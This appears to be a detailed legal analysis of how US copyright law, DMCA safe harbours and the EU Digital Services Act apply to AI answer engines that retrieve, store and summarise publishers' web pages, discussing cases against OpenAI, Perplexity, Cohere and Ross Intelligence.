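In February 2025, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled that Ross's copying of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair use. He found that Ross wanted the headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw, and that its copying harmed both Westlaw's existing business and a possible market for AI training data. He also refused to apply older cases that had excused companies for copying software while developing a new product. Those companies had to copy computer code to reach the unprotected ideas underneath, whereas Ross could have written or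 bought its own summaries.

The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, ruled against Ross in 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately.

Publishers suing Perplexity can cite the case to show that hiding the copies from users does not make them fair use. But the case concerned copying for training, and Ross's tool did not write answers. The decision also does not bind judges in New York, where the five suits against Perplexity and the main suit against OpenAI are pending.

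### OpenAI's defence of Browse

The New York Times and four other news organisations or groups are suing OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein. Stein dismissed the robots.txt claim by Ziff Davis, one of the five plaintiffs. Most of the dispute concerns training, but in September 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to rule without a trial that its retrieval of web pages, a function it calls Browse, is also lawful.

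OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes Browse as a research tool that reads public pages, extracts facts and writes an original answer with links. Browse first searches through Microsoft's Bing, it says, which returns short snippets, then requests pages and takes only an excerpt of the relevant information from each. Users don't see the excerpts, and the model limits how many words from one source can appear in its answer.

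OpenAI argues that each factor supports it. It says that its purpose differs from the publishers' purpose of reporting news and engaging readers, that the articles are published and factual, and that Browse copies only what it needs. It also reads Google Books to mean that copyright doesn't protect publishers against losing readers who no longer want an article because ChatGPT has supplied the facts. The Second Circuit did say something close to this: when a snippet happens to supply the one historical fact a searcher wants, copyright doesn't entitle the author to the lost sale.

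However, that passage described an occasional side effect of a tool for finding books, while OpenAI uses it to defend a product whose whole purpose is to supply facts. The facts are no more protected in one case than in the other, so OpenAI's argument holds as long as its answers don't reproduce the publishers' wording, but is much weaker if they do.

OpenAI also points out that in more than 96% of the instances of alleged copying by Browse, it received only a snippet from Bing and never contacted the publisher's site. This fits Resoneo's finding that the free version of ChatGPT worked from search results without opening pages. Using snippets reduces OpenAI's share of the copying but not the total, because Bing could only supply a snippet from a page that Microsoft had already stored.

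In their own motion, the publishers claim infringement at five stages, including acquisition, training, grounding (their term for retrieval) and outputs, according to PPC Land. They seek judgment on grounding and outputs only against Microsoft, because they consider those claims against OpenAI premature until Stein decides a pending request for sanctions. So if Stein denies OpenAI's motion on Browse, that alone will not mean OpenAI infringed.

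The publishers argue that chatbots replace their articles. They quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said the advantage of chatbots is that they are "actually designed to answer your question" instead of returning links (MLex, *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case*, 2026). Microsoft replies that there is no evidence of such substitution and that publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding" (MLex, *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims*, 2026).

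### Silence as permission

OpenAI's second defence of Browse is an implied licence, based on *Field* and *Parker*. OpenAI announced its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, in March 2023 and explained how to block it with two lines in robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, according to PPC Land, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the fetcher. OpenAI argues that it could reasonably take this delay as consent.

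*Meltwater* is the obvious obstacle for OpenAI, which addresses it in a footnote. OpenAI says that Meltwater had offered no expert evidence about robots.txt, and that Cote therefore assumed the file could only admit or exclude crawlers altogether. OpenAI gives its bots separate names for separate uses, so a publisher can accept one use and refuse another. This distinction is fair and answers Cote's point that the file doesn't specify what a crawler may do, but it doesn't answer the other objection, that publishers shouldn't have to act at all to keep a right the law already gives them.

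OpenAI claims a licence only for copies that it made before the publishers blocked it. That argument will also be harder to make for recent copies, because OpenAI withdrew its commitment to robots.txt for ChatGPT-User in December 2025. The courts in *Field* and *Parker* could infer permission from silence because objecting would have worked. A publisher can still block OpenAI's published network addresses, but that does not affect a copy already in Bing's index.

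### Wikimedia's middle position

On 29 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side, offering Stein a different way to divide the case. According to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, the foundation's position is that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, and that scraping a page should not count as a copyright "use" at all.

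Wikimedia has its own interest in whether retrieval is fair use. Anyone can reuse Wikipedia's text for free, but only if they give credit and share the result under the same terms. Those conditions come from a copyright licence, which an answer engine doesn't need if retrieval is fair use, so it could ignore them. Wikimedia also argues that retrieval disturbs the flow of information between authors and readers, and that neither side had explored this in depth.

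Stein accepted 56 such briefs on 6 November, and *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Wikimedia's among the filings. Most of the other filings that describe their position concern training. The United States government supports OpenAI on training but, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, also urges judges to assess each use separately for fair use and to distinguish internal copying from public outputs. That approach would let Stein approve training and still reject retrieval, as Wikimedia wants. He had not ruled when Hendrix wrote on 11 November.

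### Whether storing is a use of its own

If Wikimedia is right about scraping, and copying a page is not a separate use, then a publisher can't win the OpenAI case or others like it just by proving that a company holds its pages. The judge has to look at what the company does with them.

The statute's wording weighs against Wikimedia's position, because section 107 refers to fair use "by reproduction in copies", which treats making a copy as one kind of use. But judges have often assessed a copy by its purpose, and two trial judges in California disagreed about this within days of each other in June 2025.

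In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, but he treated Anthropic's permanent library, which included more than seven million pirated books, as a separate use that training did not excuse. Anthropic intended to keep the books whether or not it trained on them. It later settled the case for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Meta's downloading of pirated books had to be judged in light of its ultimate purpose, training. Law professor Matthew Sag takes a view closer to Chhabria's in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that getting training material from disreputable sources bears on market harm and is not a distinct use.

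Alsup's approach would put an answer engine's standing index at greater risk than a live fetch. An index can hold pages that no answer ever uses, while a page fetched for one question and then deleted serves only that answer. A shared cache is somewhere in between. The comparison has limits, because Alsup objected to piracy and allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and keep the scans. An index of openly available pages looks more like those scans than like the pirated files, although the engine's operator has not bought anything.

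### Copying for a lawful end

The case for the engines rests on the lawfulness of their answers. Anyone may report that a certain heat pump cuts out at minus 28 degrees, even if the magazine that published the figure spent months finding it. A computer can't extract that fact without first copying the page, so if the answer is lawful, it would be odd for copyright law to forbid the only practical way of producing it.

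A stored copy that feeds a competing product may still be fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied the code of Sega's video games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair, even though Accolade's games then competed with Sega's, because there was no other way to get at the unprotected functional details. OpenAI cites *Sega*, along with a 2003 decision in which another appeals court would have allowed a company to copy a database program to extract the public tax data inside it.

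In both cases, though, the information was in a form that people could not simply read, whereas the magazine's page displays the temperature to anyone who opens it. A company could have a person read the page and write down the number, or it could pay the magazine. Neither option would work well for billions of questions, but Bibas gave little weight to that kind of convenience in *Ross*. Accolade also didn't need Sega's code again once it had learned how the console worked. An answer engine that keeps a page returns to the publisher's wording for every new question, because it doesn't know in advance which facts people will want.

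The publishers' main point is that the store exists to produce something people use instead of the stored pages. After *Warhol*, they can argue that people use both the magazine and the engine to choose a heat pump, and that both are commercial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in the OpenAI case that *Warhol* seriously undermines the decisions OpenAI relies on, and that Google Books and the image search cases differ from AI training anyway. The difference is clearer for retrieval than for training. Arriba and Google showed people small pieces of a work to help them find the rest.

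Publishers can also argue that a market for these copies already exists, since several AI companies pay for them. That argument is partly circular, because an unlicensed use costs the owner a fee only if the owner is entitled to charge one. Sag similarly objects, writing about training, that a company may pay for access or to avoid a lawsuit without conceding that it needs permission to copy. However, the courts in *Texaco* and *Meltwater* counted lost licence fees because the licences were already on sale.

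A harder problem for publishers is that competition alone is not infringement. A rival magazine could lawfully draw readers away by reading the heat-pump tests and publishing a guide, in its own words, based on the same temperatures. Publishers therefore need to show that the engine's answers copy their expression, or persuade a judge that the stored copies are unlawful whatever the answers contain. *Ross* and *Texaco* are the best authorities for the second argument, but *Google Books* makes it difficult in New York.

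In Google Books, the Second Circuit cared less about how much Google copied than about how much it made available to the public. The engines therefore have the better argument for a consumer product that returns only facts, even if it keeps the pages for some time. Their argument is weaker for tools that hand over the text itself, as Anthropic's fetch tool does. A service that stores the magazine's article and delivers its paragraphs to paying customers is less like Google Books and more like TVEyes.

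## When a summary copies its source

An answer engine can have a good defence for storing the magazine's heat-pump tests and still infringe copyright in what it tells users. A judge decides that by comparing the answer with the article, regardless of how long the engine kept the page. In 2025, two trial judges in New York made three rulings on AI summaries. Judge Sidney Stein rejected a claim over summaries of news articles but allowed one over a summary of a novel to proceed. Judge Colleen McMahon allowed a claim to proceed over news "summaries", some of which copied whole paragraphs.

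### Facts, wording and what lies between

Copyright protects an author's expression, but anyone can use the facts and ideas. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from a telephone company's directory. The company had not created those facts, and listing people alphabetically took no creativity. The effort of collecting them didn't earn copyright protection, and the months the magazine spent on its heat-pump tests wouldn't either.

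Under *Feist*, copyright can also protect an original selection or arrangement of facts. Figures that depend on judgment can qualify too. In *CCC v. Maclean Hunter* (1994), the Second Circuit protected a guide's estimates of used-car values because its editors had reached them using their own expertise. A score of seven out of ten is closer to those estimates than to a measured temperature. An engine would therefore take a bigger risk by printing the magazine's whole table of scores than by mentioning a single score.

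A publisher that sues over an answer has to prove that the engine actually copied the article and that the answer is "substantially similar" to the parts that copyright protects. Actual copying is fairly easy to show when the answer links to the article. The usual test for similarity is whether an ordinary person would overlook the differences and conclude that one text came from the other. Since articles mix protected and unprotected material, judges often apply a "more discerning" test, which disregards the facts and compares only what is left. The comparison can include theme, sequence, pace and "total concept and feel", according to one of Stein's rulings (Southern District of New York, 2025).

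The leading case on news summaries is *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999). Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business articles, and the Second Circuit found that most of them infringed because they followed the articles almost sentence by sentence. The court cleared an abstract that rearranged the facts and phrased them differently, and another that used only about a fifth of an article. It declined to set a percentage below which copying is always safe.

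Shortening a text is no defence in itself. The Copyright Act gives owners control over derivative works, which are new works based on theirs, including abridgments and condensations. But a derivative work infringes only if it takes protected expression. Copyright law may therefore forbid a shortened version of an article but allow a list of its main facts, even though both are commonly called summaries.

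### One paragraph, three answers

Suppose the magazine's article contains this paragraph:

> The Norvane 12 spent its first night in our cold chamber humming like a contented cat. At minus 20 it was still heating the test house to 21 degrees. At minus 26 it began to grumble, and at minus 28 it gave up with a clunk that woke the technician. Its maker promises minus 30. Most buyers will never miss those two degrees, but anyone in northern Sweden should keep the wood stove.

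An answer engine could give its user a verbatim extract:

> At minus 26 it began to grumble, and at minus 28 it gave up with a clunk that woke the technician. Its maker promises minus 30.

The description of the pump's failure is the magazine's expression. The sentence about the maker probably isn't, because courts don't protect wording when there are few other ways to express the idea. Copying two sentences from a long article, with credit, would probably be too little to infringe, or would be fair use. The risk would grow if the engine did the same for all dozen models, because the answer would then contain much of the article's best writing.

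It could also give a close paraphrase:

> During its first night in the cold chamber, the Norvane 12 purred. It could still keep the test house at 21 degrees when it was minus 20 outside. It began to struggle at minus 26 and stopped at minus 28, with a bang loud enough to wake the technician. The manufacturer promises minus 30. Few buyers will notice the two-degree difference, but people in northern Sweden should keep their wood stove.

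This version never repeats more than four words in a row, so software that looks for copied passages might well miss it. But it makes the same points in the same order, sentence for sentence, and keeps the cat, the sleeping technician and the stove. Changing nearly all the words did not protect most of Comline's abstracts from a finding of infringement, and it would not protect an engine that rewrote the whole article this way. A single paragraph might still be too small a part of the article to infringe.

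Or the engine could state only the facts:

> In the magazine's test, the Norvane 12 stopped working at minus 28 degrees. Its manufacturer claims minus 30. At minus 20, it kept the house at 21 degrees.

This summary probably does not infringe, because it reports the measurements in a different order and leaves out the magazine's images and advice. Competition alone isn't infringement, though the magazine may lose as many readers to it as it would to the paraphrase, since somebody choosing a heat pump mainly wants the numbers.

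### News articles and a fantasy novel

Stein's first ruling, in April 2025, concerned the Center for Investigative Reporting, which runs *Mother Jones* and *Reveal*. It had sued OpenAI and Microsoft partly over what it called "abridgments" of its articles by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Most were bulleted lists or short paragraphs of facts. Stein found that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and held that no reasonable jury could call them substantially similar. He dismissed this claim with prejudice, so the Center cannot bring it again. The Center could still pursue its separate claim over outputs that repeated its articles word for word.

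Stein's ruling is good news for answer engines. In *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, law professor Diab (2026) finds it hard to see much difference in form between the Center's examples and what Perplexity or ChatGPT now writes about the news. Diab also notes that two of the examples included long verbatim extracts. Stein's stated reasons do not fit those two very well, so another judge might treat similar examples differently.

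Publishers have also tried to protect their facts through other areas of law. In the same opinion, Stein dismissed claims by the *New York Times* and a group of regional papers under "hot news", a state-law doctrine that can stop a competitor from free riding on time-sensitive information. The *Times* had included in its claim recommendations from Wirecutter, its product-review site, which is in much the same position as the heat-pump magazine. In October 2026, another judge rejected an antitrust case over Google's AI summaries but expressed sympathy for publishers who were losing money, according to AppleInsider's *Judge gives Google legal permission to steal content for AI summaries* (2026).

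On 27 October 2025, Stein reached a different result in a class action against OpenAI by book authors, including George R.R. Martin. They objected to ChatGPT's summaries of their books and its outlines for possible sequels. They had not attached any of these outputs to their complaint, but Stein agreed to consider examples they submitted later. OpenAI compared the outputs with the news summaries he had cleared in April.

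Stein rejected the comparison. He reproduced a detailed summary of Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* and found that a jury could consider it substantially similar to the book, because it conveyed the "overall tone and feel" through the plot, characters and themes. He reached the same conclusion about an outline for a sequel. But the news summaries had repeated only elements that copyright doesn't protect, as Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains.

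The two decisions can be reconciled because a novelist invents the events in a story and a reporter doesn't. A detailed account of the plot of Martin's novel repeats his own creation, even if every sentence is new. An engine can therefore recount the news in much more detail than a novel.

It remains unclear how much detail a summary of a novel can include before it infringes. Stein compared the outputs with works that courts had ruled against in two earlier cases, a guidebook to the television series *Twin Peaks* and illustrated children's versions of classic novels. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* objects that ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* had fewer than 580 words, while the guidebook had 128 pages. The law professor Matthew Sag, whom Diab quotes, argues that if such summaries infringe, so do countless plot summaries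 on Wikipedia.

The objection is strong, but Stein decided less than it implies. He acknowledged that the ChatGPT summaries were less detailed than the earlier books, and he held only that a jury could find them similar. According to a passage quoted in *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, most of the authors' other examples were "significantly less detailed" than the two he reproduced, and he did not rule on them individually. He also expressly left open the question of fair use, which would be a short plot summary's best defence.

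### Advance Local Media v. Cohere

The most important ruling for answer engines concerns Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models mainly to businesses. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes, the *Guardian* and Vox Media, sued it over its Command models. When their retrieval feature is on, the models look up outside sources, including the publishers' sites, and use them to answer.

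The publishers allege that Command gave users full copies, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries" of their articles. They also object to a feature called Under the Hood, which lets users open the documents an answer is based on. According to the complaint, it displayed whole articles, even ones behind a paywall on the publisher's own site.

Cohere asked the court to dismiss the part of the infringement claim about substitutive summaries. It argued that Command puts "the abstracted facts into new and original sentences", which copyright allows. Where Command did copy the publishers' expression, Cohere said, it copied too little to infringe. It cited *Nihon* to argue that copying about a fifth of an article is generally acceptable, while copying well over half usually isn't.

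McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, agreed that Cohere may republish the facts in the articles. But the publishers' 75 examples, which filled 125 pages, did not look like mere lists of facts. The publishers said that 50 included verbatim copies and the other 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. In one, Command responded to "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter" by returning eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes.

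McMahon held that these examples raised a question for a jury. She rejected the percentage argument, noting that *Nihon* itself had warned against deciding infringement by counting words. She also considered the publishers' allegation that some outputs imitated an article's organisation, writing style and punctuation.

McMahon's decision doesn't conflict with Stein's April ruling, because the evidence was so different. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* calls Cohere's argument almost frivolous given the examples, but adds that Cohere may have been talking only about outputs that did not reproduce articles. McMahon did not read the motion that way, so she did not rule on whether a summary that paraphrases an article without copying any passage would infringe.

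### What a refusal to dismiss decides

Like the judge in Reddit's case, McMahon took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. She did not find that Cohere had infringed, and she did not consider fair use. Her refusal let the publishers collect evidence, and the two sides were still exchanging it in June 2026. Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsrooms' policies on using AI.

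Evidence about ordinary users could change the case later. The publishers' investigators had produced all 75 examples, and Cohere said they had to break its terms of service to do so. McMahon considered that irrelevant at this stage, partly because outsiders cannot see what other customers receive. Chat GPT Is Eating the World expects it to matter much more later, since outputs that only a skilled investigator can provoke are weak evidence of normal use. The *New Yorker* prompt doesn't look like a trick, although its unusual wording suggests whoever typed it had the article in mind.

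In OpenAI's own case, its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim copying from the publishers' works, or 0.00012%, according to PPC Land. The publishers' experts reported rates in the same range or lower. In a separate test, OpenAI's side tried to extract 19 articles with more than 9,400 prompts and obtained an average of 2.3% of their content.

Those figures make it hard to argue that ChatGPT's users routinely receive copied articles. But the search counted only verbatim copying, so it would have missed the close paraphrase of the heat-pump paragraph. The figures also don't show how Command behaves. A model can copy an article more easily from its input than from its training, and the share of the 20 million conversations that involved retrieved pages isn't public.

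McMahon also let the publishers argue that Cohere is liable for its users' infringement. That part of the ruling may not last, because the Supreme Court has since narrowed such claims in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the news publishers suing OpenAI dropped the theory that OpenAI materially contributed to users' infringement. The claim that Cohere itself copied the articles does not depend on that theory.

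### Claims without a ruling

In December 2025, Stein ruled on Ziff Davis's complaint and let further claims over ChatGPT's outputs continue, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). As in the authors' case, the ruling addressed only the complaint.

Perplexity has also argued that the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* failed to identify infringing outputs for "nearly every asserted copyright", and in April 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss their output claims on that basis (MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026) summarises the motion). The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December. If the judge agrees, a publisher that found ten copied articles could not use them to sue over its whole archive, and would have to prompt the engine about each article separately. A claim over the engine's index would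 be much easier to bring, because a single crawl can copy the entire archive.

Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that news organisations must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI dilutes the market for human journalism. The dilution argument would apply even to answers that contain only facts. However, it concerns market harm under fair use, so it comes up only after a publisher has shown that the AI company copied something protected, such as articles for training.

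### The argument from search

Diab thinks the parties have concentrated too much on whether summaries resemble their sources. He argues that even a summary that resembles its source may be fair use, because an answer engine does much more than abridge. It draws on many sources at once, picks out a detail that may be buried in one of them, and keeps track of the conversation as the user moves to a related subject. A reader of a summary can ask for an explanation that a ten-year-old would understand, or compare the article with others. On this view, answer engines offer help with an inquiry, and the market for that is different from the market for articles.

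Diab's main precedent is *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders. People could use the recorders to infringe copyright, but also for lawful purposes such as watching a broadcast later. Diab argues that courts should likewise judge an answer engine by the full range of its uses instead of its worst summaries.

One weakness of the analogy is that Sony's customers made the recordings at home, on machines Sony no longer controlled, while an answer-engine company runs the system that retrieves the article and writes the answer. Companies dispute that this makes them the ones who copy. McMahon rejected a similar argument from Cohere because the publishers alleged that the company had designed Command to deliver their articles, not merely that customers could misuse it.

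*Fox News v. TVEyes* is also a problem for Diab's argument, because the usefulness of TVEyes's search did not excuse its ten-minute clips. By the same reasoning, letting users ask follow-up questions wouldn't excuse a first answer that contained eight paragraphs of a magazine article. In a report that Diab quotes, the Copyright Office similarly considers RAG less likely to be transformative when its purpose is to summarise or abridge the retrieved works than when it provides links.

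In their brief of 23 October 2026, the publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft argue that chatbots answering from their articles have the same purpose as the articles, to deliver news to readers (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). This is probably too broad, because someone who asks which of six newspapers first reported a story is using the articles for a purpose none of them was written to serve. But a person who asks what this morning's column said and reads a close paraphrase is using the chatbot as a substitute for the newspaper.

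Diab accepts that it would weigh strongly against fair use if most of the engines' summaries closely resembled the originals and users often stopped at the first answer. The companies could use their logs to measure how often users continue, but the public doesn't have those logs. The argument from search is most convincing for answers that combine facts from several sources, but those answers seldom need a fair use defence for their wording. It is least convincing for near copies, which do need one.

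### Why storage and output can come apart

An engine can store the magazine's entire archive and tell users only the temperatures. Another can paraphrase each page sentence by sentence, even if it deletes its copies. The copyright claims would differ between the two cases.

| | Answer states only the facts | Answer closely follows the article |
|---|---|---|
| Page fetched live and deleted | Possible claim over the brief working copy | Claim over the answer, and possibly the working copy |
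| Page kept in a standing index | Possible claim over the stored copy | Claims over the answer and the stored copy |

A model can produce infringing text without retrieving anything. The authors in the *Game of Thrones* case are suing over what ChatGPT can write about books after training on them, so deleting every cached web page would not affect their claim.

The remedies differ too. An engine can reduce the risk in its answers by limiting how much it takes from any one source, as OpenAI says ChatGPT does, or by checking each draft against the retrieved text. The check would have to compare structure as well as wording, or it would approve a paraphrase that follows the source's structure. It would also need the article's text when the model writes the answer, so deleting the page too early could make copying harder to catch. In the OpenAI case, the United States government has urged Judge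 Stein to address infringing outputs through remedies aimed at those outputs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The government was defending training, but a company could make the same argument about its index.

Some features turn stored text into output. Cohere's Under the Hood feature allegedly let users read the retrieved articles in full, so even a purely factual answer could come with an infringing copy of its source. A saved answer can cause a similar problem. If an engine deletes the magazine's article but keeps a close paraphrase and gives it to the next forty-nine people who ask, the magazine's expression is still in the engine's cache.

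## Whether an answer engine is a protected intermediary

Suppose the magazine proves that an answer engine copied its heat-pump tests, and a court rejects fair use. The company that runs the engine could still try to avoid damages by claiming a safe harbour, which limits the liability of intermediaries that meet certain conditions. It could also argue that a user, rather than the company, made the copy. Perplexity is making this argument against several publishers.

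### Why intermediaries have protection

Anyone who runs a network can infringe copyright without intending to or knowing it. *File Caching on the Internet* explains that a cache works only if it makes identical copies of all the cacheable information that passes through it, much of which is copyrighted.

Congress enacted section 512 of the DMCA because it feared that crippling liability would discourage investment in the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. Section 512 covers four functions: carrying data, caching it, hosting material for users, and helping people find material online. A company that qualifies pays no damages for that function and faces only limited injunctions. In return, it must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, among other duties.

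In all four functions, somebody other than the intermediary chooses the material, and a copyright owner can usually sue that person instead. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* argues that generative AI upsets the assumptions behind this arrangement, which Congress designed for businesses such as access providers and web hosts. An answer engine often chooses the pages itself and always writes the text its user reads.

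Because an answer engine chooses pages and rewrites them, it also can't use the protection for carriers in section 512(a), which might otherwise cover a live fetch. A carrier can't select the material or change its content. Section 512(c) protects hosting, but only of material stored at a user's direction. That could include a document someone uploads to a chatbot, but is unlikely to include a page the engine found itself.

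### The caching conditions

Section 512(b), on caching, looks more promising. It protects "intermediate and temporary storage", but only if the provider meets every applicable condition.

Every engine meets the requirement that **someone else put the material online**, since the magazine published its own tests.

The page must also have passed through the provider's network **at a user's direction**. A user who pastes the page's address into ChatGPT arguably directs the engine to fetch it, but one who asks which heat pumps work at minus 25 only directs the engine to find an answer. A crawler that fills a standing index acts before any user has asked a question.

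The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Limitation on Liability for System Caching*, puts this condition more strictly. It requires that the material did not travel "to, from, or at the request of" the defendant. An answer engine's fetcher both requests the page and receives it, so the engine might fail this test even when a user pastes in the page's address. The judge in *Field v. Google* read the condition more generously, treating Google's own crawler as the person requesting the page, and granted Google the safe harbour. Neither the instruction nor *Field* binds other courts, but an engine with a standing index could qualify only on the *Field* reading.

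The storage must be automatic and temporary, and its purpose must be to supply later users who request the page from its publisher. An ordinary shared cache serves readers who have asked for the magazine's page, but most users of an answer engine never ask for it. A company could say that a user who supplies the page's address has asked for it, but that would cover only some of the answers the company's engine writes from the copy. Retention is less of a problem for shared page caches, because the court in *Field* accepted 14 to 20 days as temporary. An index that keeps pages indefinitely would have trouble qualifying as temporary.

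Answer engines have the most trouble meeting the condition of **no modification**. The U.S. Code's *Title 17* requires the provider to pass the material to later users "without modification to its content". An engine that writes an answer doesn't do this, however accurate the answer is. Giving a developer the extracted text of a page removes the page's advertising. According to Digital Law Online, a legal treatise, the Senate committee that considered the bill gave the example of a provider that changes the advertising on a cached page without permission, so a company might struggle to argue that extraction changes only the format.

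Engines may also lose part of a page's text. Chen and colleagues found that xAI reads only the first 0.5 MB and doesn't tell the user. The Cache-Control setting no-transform is the closest thing publishers have to a technical rule against modification. It restricts changes by intermediaries, but not what the program that finally consumes the page does with it. A company that says it is the final consumer, and so may ignore no-transform, will find it harder to argue in court that it is an intermediary.

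The provider must obey the publisher's refresh rules if the publisher sends them through a generally accepted industry protocol. Cache-Control is an obvious candidate, and the shared caches of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI mostly did not follow it in tests. The duty does not apply if the publisher uses such rules to "prevent or unreasonably impair" caching, and an engine could argue that a magazine does this by marking all its pages no-store. A ten-minute max-age may therefore give the magazine a better legal argument than no-store. It allows some caching, so a company that kept the page for a day would not have that excuse.

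A cache must not interfere with technology that returns usage data to the publisher, such as a script that counts readers. The publisher should receive the data it would have had if each later user had come to it directly, unless the technology seriously slows the provider's system. When an engine answers forty-nine people from a stored page, the magazine learns nothing about them. The company might argue that failing to run a script is different from interfering with it. That argument could work for a program that never runs scripts, but it is weak if the company strips out the script and then supplies the text to other people.

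If the publisher requires a **password or payment**, the provider may give access to the stored material "in significant part" only to users who have met the requirement. This condition doesn't affect openly available pages. An engine that obtains a paywalled article and lets customers who haven't paid for it read it would not meet the condition. If the engine gives them only a single temperature from the article, the provider could argue that it hasn't given access to a significant part.

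**Removal on notice** is less useful to publishers than it sounds, because it applies only when somebody put the material online without the copyright owner's permission. Even then, the cache has to remove its copy only after the original site has removed the material or a court has ordered its removal. The magazine authorised its own page, so it can't use this condition to have an engine's copy deleted.

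Applied to the three arrangements, the conditions give these results:

| Condition | Live fetch | Shared page cache | Standing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else put the page online | Met | Met | Met |
| Transmission at a user's direction | Arguable if the user gave the address | Arguable for the first user, on the same basis | Not met, unless courts follow *Field* |
| Automatic, temporary storage for later users who request the page | Not met, because there are no later users | Automatic and probably temporary, but most users request an answer | Automatic, but possibly not temporary, and most users request an answer |
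| No modification | Not met if the user gets an answer | Not met for answers, doubtful for extracted text | Not met for answers, doubtful for extracted text |
| Refresh rules obeyed | Nothing to refresh | Mostly not met by the three developer services tested | Depends on how the company updates the index |
| Usage data returned | The server logs a request, but reader-counting scripts don't run | Probably not met for later users | Probably not met |
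| Passwords and payment respected | Met for open pages | Met for open pages, but not if non-subscribers can read a paywalled article | Met for open pages, but not if non-subscribers can read a paywalled article |
| Removal on notice | No stored copy to remove | Applies only to pages posted without permission | Applies only to pages posted without permission |

No arrangement qualifies for protection under section 512(b) if the product is a newly written answer. Deleting pages quickly doesn't help, since the section exists to protect copies that serve later users, and a live fetch keeps none. A shared page cache comes closest to qualifying. A company could probably improve its position by following max-age and showing users the publisher's actual page, including its scripts, when they ask for it. This would resemble Google's old "Cached" link, but the company would still need another defence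 for the answer.

The arguments for the safe harbour and for fair use also conflict. To show fair use, a company stresses how much its answer differs from the article, but a cache operator has to show that it passed the article on unchanged. Lawyers can argue both in the alternative, but one answer seems unlikely to satisfy both tests.

### Search tools

Section 512(d) protects a company that refers or links users to infringing material through an "information location tool", such as a directory, an index or a hyperlink. To qualify, the company must quickly remove or disable access to the material once it learns that the material infringes or receives a proper notice. It also must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

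An answer engine includes such a tool. If it links to a pirated copy of the heat-pump tests, the company could claim protection for the link whether it fetched the page live, took it from a shared cache or found it in an index. The company would have to respond to notices differently in each case. It could delete an entry from a standing index, but with live fetching it would need a list of addresses to avoid, or the next search might return the same link.

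None of this covers the answer, though. Section 512(d) applies to liability for sending people to infringing material elsewhere, and the magazine's complaint is that the engine copied a lawful page and made a visit unnecessary. Because the statute uses the word "index", companies could argue that it also protects the copying needed to build one, but that would be reading a lot into a provision about referring and linking. A conventional search engine also has to rely on fair use for its stored pages, as Google did with books.

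### The Digital Services Act

Articles 4, 5 and 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) similarly protect carriers, caches and hosts from liability for other people's illegal content, including content that infringes copyright. A court can still order any of them to stop an infringement.

Article 5 covers the "automatic, intermediate and temporary" storage of information that a recipient of the service provided. The provider may store the information only to make its onward transmission to other recipients, at their request, more efficient or more secure. The provider must not modify the information or interfere with lawful technology for collecting usage data, and it must follow the conditions on access and the industry's usual rules for updating the information. Once it knows that the original has gone, or that an authority has ordered its removal, it must act quickly to remove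 its own copy.

That last duty is broader than the American condition, because it also applies to pages posted with permission. If the magazine withdrew its tests and told an engine so, the engine would have to delete its copy to keep any protection under Article 5. Seiden and colleagues found chatbots using text from offline sites, but the companies wouldn't necessarily have breached this duty, since they may not have known the sites were offline.

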